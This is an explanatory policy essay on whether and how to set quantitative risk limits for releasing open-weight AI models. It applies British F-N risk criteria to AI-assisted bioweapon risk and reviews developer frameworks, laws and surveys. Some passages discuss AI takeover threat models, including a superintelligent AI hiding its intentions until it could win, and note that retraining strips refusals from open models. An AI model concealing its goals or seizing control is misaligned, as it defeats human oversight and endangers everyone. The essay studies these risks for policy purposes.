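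Even if the software figure applied to AI, it would overstate the added benefit of open weights. A regulator deciding whether to allow them needs to know how much more people would gain than if the same model were available only through its developer. That difference may be close to zero for many users, such as someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, but it is larger for the hospital with private records.

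The evidence that open weights help outside scrutiny is better, though it consists of individual cases. Researchers found the weakness in Evo 2's filtering by examining the model's internal activity, which they could not have done through an ordinary online service. But they didn't need everyone else to have the weights too, so vetted access could preserve most of the benefit to scrutiny and safety research. It would do much less to spread power, since somebody would still decide who got access.

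### Greenblatt's case for tolerating the deaths

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made an unusually explicit attempt to weigh the deaths against the benefits. He considered open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs, such as people with an undergraduate science degree, make biological weapons. Anthropic had just said it could not rule out this ability in its closed model Claude Opus 4, and Greenblatt thought other developers probably had such models or soon would.

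He estimated that open models at this level would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only closed models with good safeguards had the ability. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large pandemic. He put the death toll of COVID-19 at around 30 million and thought open models would raise the yearly chance of something similar by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points.

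If the annual chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million people rose by exactly 0.1 percentage points, that would mean an average of 30,000 more deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the chance would have to rise by about 0.33 points, or some of the pandemics would have to be much deadlier than COVID-19. Righetti's median estimates imply 24,000 added deaths a year, from epidemics that are more frequent but on average about a tenth as deadly. Greenblatt's case would also be above the scaled British line, because even a 0.1 per cent chance a year is about 18 times the limit for an event that kills 30 million people.

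Greenblatt didn't think ordinary benefits could make up for this. He valued each death at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that, open weights would have to make world output roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent higher than it would be if the same models stayed closed, and he doubted that they would.

Greenblatt thought the releases might still be worth tolerating because they could help reduce larger risks from AI. He put the chance that AI systems would one day take control from humanity at roughly 30 per cent, and expected takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20 per cent of people. With open weights, researchers outside the AI companies can retrain capable models, remove their refusals and study how they work inside, which may help them keep later systems under control. Open models also make the public more aware of what AI can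 do. He acknowledged that they also help outsiders make AI more capable, which he considered probably bad, but he thought their overall benefit in reducing these larger risks probably outweighed the deaths from the releases.

He could reach this conclusion despite such a high death toll because the expected deaths from a takeover are far higher, at about 1.6 billion (20 per cent of 8.2 billion people). Open models would have to reduce that total by only about one part in 16,000 to offset 100,000 deaths. The conclusion can therefore hold even if the pandemic estimate is far off. But nobody can measure an effect that small, or even be sure of its direction. If open weights made a takeover more likely by the same proportion, they would add another 100,000 expected deaths.

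Greenblatt declined to advocate release, because the loss of life would be high and the benefit uncertain. He also thought that people mainly worried about AI takeover should not campaign against release. He considered it aggressive for a company to release such a model unless an impartial and legitimate third party had made the decision. He wanted any company that went ahead to filter out virology data and publicly call for better DNA screening.

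He also expected open weights to become harmful overall once models could significantly speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help, and probably also once they could accelerate the development of new biological weapons. Models have become much more capable since he wrote, so a regulator would have to check those conditions again before relying on his argument. He added that the benefits of open weights would be substantially smaller if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. Such access would allow the same research with a much lower risk of deaths.

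One critic replied that safety researchers had mostly worked with models of 8 or 32 billion parameters and had barely used the largest open models of the time, DeepSeek's V3 and R1. If so, developers could publish small models and withhold the largest, and researchers would keep most of the benefit until small models became dangerous too. Developers would also lose few customers by filtering biology out of small models, since most customers prefer large ones.

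This objection seems strong, although it is based on an informal check of what researchers were using. It may weaken with time, because better tools should make large models easier to study. Some researchers were already using models with 70 billion parameters, which could come fairly close to the best available.

### Whether benefits can justify a risk above the line

HSE doesn't let benefits justify a risk above its upper limit, apart from exceptional cases. It treats the limit as a matter of equity, meaning that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, which gains to other people can't override. Below the limit, it mainly weighs costs against benefits. Greenblatt's argument rests entirely on that kind of weighing, so under HSE's rules it could justify a risk above the limit only as an exceptional reason.

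HSE recognises that regulators who apply strict limits may base decisions on unrealistic worst cases and pay too much for safety. It also accepts that people may tolerate different risks in peace and in war. An exception might therefore be reasonable if refusing a release would clearly lead to more deaths than allowing it. But the regulator's evidence that the release would save lives would have to be at least as good as its evidence that the release would cause deaths, and an unmeasured effect of one part in 16,000 does not come close to meeting that standard.

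It also matters who gets the benefits. HSE points out that electricity kills a few people every year but saves many more, for instance by heating homes and running life-support machines. The people at risk are mostly those who use it. Workers at a chemical plant at least receive a wage, and HSE tolerates ten times as much individual risk for them as for neighbours who have the risk imposed on them. Most of the people an epidemic would kill are in the neighbours' position. They may never have used the model, while the profits and convenience go to its developer and users.

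This objection applies more strongly to an argument from economic growth than to Greenblatt's, since a lower chance of AI takeover would protect everyone. A regulator could make a release fairer by requiring the developer to pay for DNA screening, outbreak detection or vaccines. These measures would protect people who never use the model and would also lower its F-N curve.

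## How AI developers and governments set limits now, and who could set a line

Developers still decide whether to publish a model's weights, and most of the limits they have set describe what a model can do. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. The promise allowed several kinds of threshold, including estimates of risk. By February 2025, capability thresholds were the most common kind, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). The Forum accepts that risk thresholds, which state a likelihood and a severity of harm, have the most direct link to effects on society, but it considers them hard to use while AI has so little accident history.

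### Severity without frequency

In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI scored twelve developers' safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The overall scores, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, ranged from 8 to 34 per cent. Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance, with 22 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13. The other nine scored below 10.

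Several of the policies describe the harm they are meant to prevent, but none gives a probability at which the developer would accept that harm. The table compares four of them with HSE's criterion. Meta's entry comes from a newer version of its policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026.

| Policy | Harm | Highest tolerated frequency |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage | Not stated |
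| OpenAI | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", undefined | Not stated |
| Meta | "Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss" | Not stated |
| HSE | 50 deaths | Once in 5,000 years |

xAI's figure is half of an anchor point. If xAI added a frequency of once in 10,000 years, the point would lie exactly on the British line. Without a frequency, the policy doesn't distinguish a model that would cause such an event every decade from one that would cause it once in a million years.

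The scores reflect what companies have written down, not what they do, and SaferAI chose a demanding standard. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score only 54 per cent. SaferAI also helped write the policy of the Emirati company G42, which was one of those it assessed.

The companies without a published policy matter more for open weights, because five of them have released the weights of prominent models. Mistral, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) had signed the Seoul commitments but not published a policy, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed nor published one.

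Developers can also loosen limits they wrote themselves. xAI's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. By then xAI had released its Grok 4 model, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft.

Meta's revision is harder to judge. Its 2025 policy ruled out releasing a high-risk model, while the 2026 version allows deployment once safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". But Meta also made it easier for a model to count as high-risk. The model now only has to "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, whereas before it had to make the scenario possible in a way nothing else could.

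Meta gives some numerical thresholds for accepting a model. In one example, a model has to refuse or safely answer at least 80 per cent of a set of requests related to biological weapons, and at least 40 per cent under typical adversarial attacks. These figures are the share of requests the model handles safely. Converting them to a frequency of harm would require estimating how many people will make such requests and what they could do with the answers.

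Refusal rates are weak evidence that an open-weight model is safe, because attackers can retrain the model. Under its testing rules, Meta assumes before an open release that they will, and it trains the model on the dangerous subject to see how capable it could become. If Meta applies that assumption consistently, it can't rely on refusals to qualify a dangerous model for open release. It would have to show that the retrained model still lacked the dangerous ability.

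### Using a risk limit to set a capability limit

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides what likelihood and severity of harm is tolerable. It then models how a capability could lead to that harm, and works out how capable an AI model could be before the risk exceeded the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and release decisions depend mainly on tests of whether a model has reached it.

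The worked comparison with the scaled British line produced one such threshold. Under it, an open model could be released if it raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus from 1 per cent to no more than about 4.3 per cent.

The same risk limit produces a different capability threshold for a closed model. Suppose, for illustration, that a closed model's safeguards kept nine in ten would-be attackers from getting any help. The share of the remaining tenth able to make a virus could then rise to about 34 per cent before the risk reached the limit. Tse and colleagues recommend stricter capability thresholds for open weights but don't specify how much stricter. A risk limit and an estimate of how well the safeguards work would determine the difference.

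Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in starting from risk. A risk threshold directly concerns harm to society, whereas a capability may turn out to be harmless. It can express biological and cyber risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, so that a developer doesn't spend heavily on the smaller danger. It also ties the risk estimate to a decision and leaves developers free to find cheaper ways of reducing the risk. A company that sets its threshold in advance also can't look at a finished model and then decide that its risk is acceptable.

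Their main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There are few past incidents, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have the intelligence about who might attack. A company that must stay below a threshold also has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of an attack to a different assessor, so that no one assessor controls the result. Righetti's six numbers could easily be divided among assessors in this way.

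Another objection is that general-purpose AI, like electricity, has more uses than its developer can foresee or should be responsible for. Koessler and colleagues reply that a regulator can limit which harms count toward a threshold. They think a threshold is most justified where a single event could do great harm and no downstream developer could be held responsible instead. Open-weight models fit this description fairly well, because a person who removes the safeguards downstream is often anonymous.

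Agreeing on a number remains a problem because it involves judgements about the value of a life and how cautious to be. Koessler and colleagues point out that developers already make these judgements implicitly every time they release a model.

They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve. A company whose estimate exceeded the threshold might have to run further tests or notify a regulator, which could have a veto. This is close to using an F-N line as a screen.

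The proposal makes sense, but setting capability thresholds this way still requires a good risk estimate. The figure of 4.3 per cent depends on how many graduates would attempt an attack. If ten times as many would try as Righetti assumes, the risk would be over the line even without AI, and no capability threshold could bring it back under. The main benefit is that the assessor makes the estimate before anyone knows which company's model will fail, so there is less pressure to adjust it.

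### A framework for open weights, without numbers

In November 2026 Tse and colleagues published the most detailed attempt so far to adapt these ideas to open weights. They wrote that risk thresholds specific to open-weight models "have not yet been articulated". The source they cite for this dates from July 2024, but their own framework doesn't provide such thresholds either.

It asks developers to consider four things together. The deployment environment is where people will run the model and under what controls. The threat source is who or what could cause the harm, including attackers, accidents and faults in the model. The enabling capability is what the model can do, judged by what a well-resourced outsider could get it to do after retraining. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example because DNA suppliers screen their orders.

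A release crosses the threshold when the first three create more risk than resilience can absorb. The framework's three zones then determine what the developer does:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, including from modified copies | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with safeguards | Restrict access or release in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a red line for a particular danger | Suspend the release |

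If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can only rely on others to respond, for example by removing it from hosting sites or strengthening public defences.

The four dimensions cover most of what a frequency estimate needs. In Righetti's terms, the threat source determines how many people have the means and how many would try. The enabling capability determines how many could make a virus. The deployment environment and resilience affect whether an attacker gets caught, whether an outbreak spreads and how many people die. A developer who estimated those numbers could draw an F-N curve. Tse and colleagues instead recommend a "holistic judgment", so two developers could assess the same model and put it in different zones without either making a mistake.

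Tse and colleagues observe that the same model can be above or below the threshold depending on the resilience of the society that receives it. Published weights are available to every society at once, including those with no DNA screening and few hospitals, and an epidemic that starts in one of them can spread to the rest. A cautious assessor would therefore have to base the assessment on the least resilient countries.

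### What the law requires

The wording of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a frequency-and-severity limit. Koessler and colleagues note that it requires measures against the risks of the most powerful general-purpose models to take account of "their severity and probability". The Act sets no limit for either. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice and sending their safety framework to the EU's AI Office. The Code requires criteria for accepting risk, but developers write these themselves, in tiers based mainly on capabilities, and estimates of risk are optional.

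Open-weight models that pose systemic risk are covered too. Their developers have to test them, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, according to Tse and colleagues. Anyone who modifies a model enough to change its risks significantly becomes responsible for it as a provider. This rule may work for a company that builds a product on open weights, but it would hardly work for someone who posts an uncensored copy under a false name.

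California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The 50-death threshold happens to match HSE's anchor point, but the law doesn't specify a probability comparable to HSE's "once in 5,000 years".

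SB-53 also allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer breaks its own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* says it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. These fines make developers' promises more credible, but they also give developers a reason to promise less. A developer that wrote down a tolerable frequency would take on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids. Congress has not passed a law that would set the same figure for every developer.

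### Who could draw a line

Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and found that public agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk. Companies then have to show that they meet it, and inspections follow. AI companies mostly set the acceptable level themselves and do their own checks on whether they meet it.

Developers know their models best, but they profit from a release while strangers bear most of the risk. For that reason, Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice. But a regulator's legitimacy is also limited, because choosing the level and slope of an F-N line means deciding how many deaths to tolerate for the sake of a benefit, which British officials long regarded as a political matter. A legislature could set the level and slope and leave a technical agency to estimate each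 model's curve, so that the agency could not move the line when an important developer's model failed to meet it.

A national body can bind only the developers under its authority. The scaled British allowance lets releases add 0.11 percentage points to the present yearly chance of an epidemic. If the United States and China each let their own developers use that whole amount, the yearly chance could reach 0.37 per cent, above the limit of 0.26 per cent, even though each country's developers had stayed within their allowance.

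International bodies usually leave detailed risk thresholds to national authorities. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, issues standards and inspects nuclear plants but does not set these thresholds. As a result, Behrens and Özcan report, the United States tolerates severe core damage up to once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, while France tolerates it only once in 100,000. This difference is easier to accept for reactors because many of the people most at risk live in the country that licensed the plant. With open weights, the most permissive country with a capable developer would in effect set the level of risk for everyone.

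An international agreement would therefore need to fix at least the total, and perhaps how countries share it. According to Tse and colleagues, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI has said that shared thresholds are urgently needed. No international body has the power to impose a shared threshold. A national line could do some good in the meantime, especially in a country whose developers lead the field, but it would have to be judged by the releases it prevented.

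### What surveys can contribute

If a line is a political choice, the public's views should count. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians. In the survey, 94 per cent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, but only 23 per cent trusted technology companies to make sure AI is safe.

The aviation standard could set very different limits depending on whether it applies to deaths per year or to each use. Noetel gives the risk of flying as 1 death in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. A limit of 150 deaths a year from AI would allow an epidemic that kills 2.7 million people on average only once in 18,000 years. Righetti's median estimate of the present-day risk of a deliberate epidemic, before any AI release, is already about 27 times that limit. If the standard instead applies to each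 use, and people have a billion conversations a day with AI, a risk of 1 in 30 million per conversation would allow about 12,000 deaths a year, 80 times as many. Respondents could not have chosen between these limits unless someone had explained the difference.

Questions that include a trade-off are more informative. Four in five respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 per cent. Half would refuse even a 1 per cent risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. These answers suggest that many Australians would want a strict line and would give up a lot for it. But the questions are about advanced AI in general, and someone who wants to delay superintelligence may not mind the release of a particular open model.

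None of the reported answers helps set the slope either. A survey that did would have to ask people to choose between, say, one event with 100,000 deaths and a hundred events with 1,000 each, and it would have to include people outside Australia. Surveys can't yet produce the line, but they can show whether a proposed line is far out of step with public opinion, and they can refute developers' claims that the public accepts the present risks.

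### A line in advance, or after the first disaster

In July 2026, the Trump administration was reportedly considering limits on open-weight models. On 24 July, 32 technology companies and industry organisations published a letter against "premature restrictions". According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the signatories acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Chow's *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (2026) reports that the signatories also feared restrictions would drive users to Chinese systems. By 3 August, more than 270 organisations had signed, according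 to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

Anthropic didn't sign, although it too opposed a blanket ban (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026). It supported open models without dangerous capabilities. The critic Mike Masnick thought this amounted to a ban on everything that makes open models good (*Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, 2026). Both positions depend on a threshold, because "premature" implies that restrictions could one day be justified and "dangerous" implies a level of danger, but neither camp has put a number on it.

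In August the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that campaigners should wait. He thinks the public resists preparing for disasters but reacts strongly, or too strongly, once one has begun, so restrictions are worth fighting for in advance only if the first incident would come too late for a response. He thinks this applies to a takeover by superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it could win, but not to hacking, where governments would step in long before the internet collapsed.

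He applies the same reasoning to biological attacks. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median death toll of the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He predicts that somebody will use AI to kill two people with anthrax, and that governments will panic and ban everything.

Alexander also states the main weakness of this argument. Attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no attempt while AI is only slightly helpful, and the first incident could be enormous. He accepts the risk because he expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and because he thinks hacking alone will alarm people enough.

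Much depends on speed, as a rough calculation shows. Going from twice as effective to about a thousand times as effective takes nine doublings. Suppose that small AI-assisted attacks happen once every three years, about as often as publicly recorded ricin cases in the United States, and that any one would serve as a warning.

| Time for effectiveness to double | Time from 2 to 1,000 times | Chance of no warning |
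|---|---|---|
| One year | 9 years | 5% |
| Three months | 27 months | 47% |

Both doubling times are invented. A real attack might not count as a warning, because the police may not discover that the attacker used AI, or because a ricin case may not persuade a government to act against epidemics.

Even a clear warning would come too late for weights already published, and if progress is fast, these may include models far more dangerous than the one the attacker used. Alexander's argument is therefore weaker for open weights than for products that can be recalled. It is also weaker for biology than for hacking, because a contagious virus can do most of its damage before a government responds.

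He may well be right about what will happen, though. Behrens and Özcan note that several industries had no risk thresholds until after a conspicuous accident. The United States introduced safety rules for federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. Campaigners who demand a strict limit now could use up all their influence and get nothing.

A government could draw a line before enforcing it. It could agree on the line's level and slope now, require developers to publish how their risk estimates compare with it, and decide in advance what evidence would make it binding. This would burden open-weight developers far less than a ban. It would also protect them if Alexander is right about the panic, because they could argue that models below the line should stay legal.
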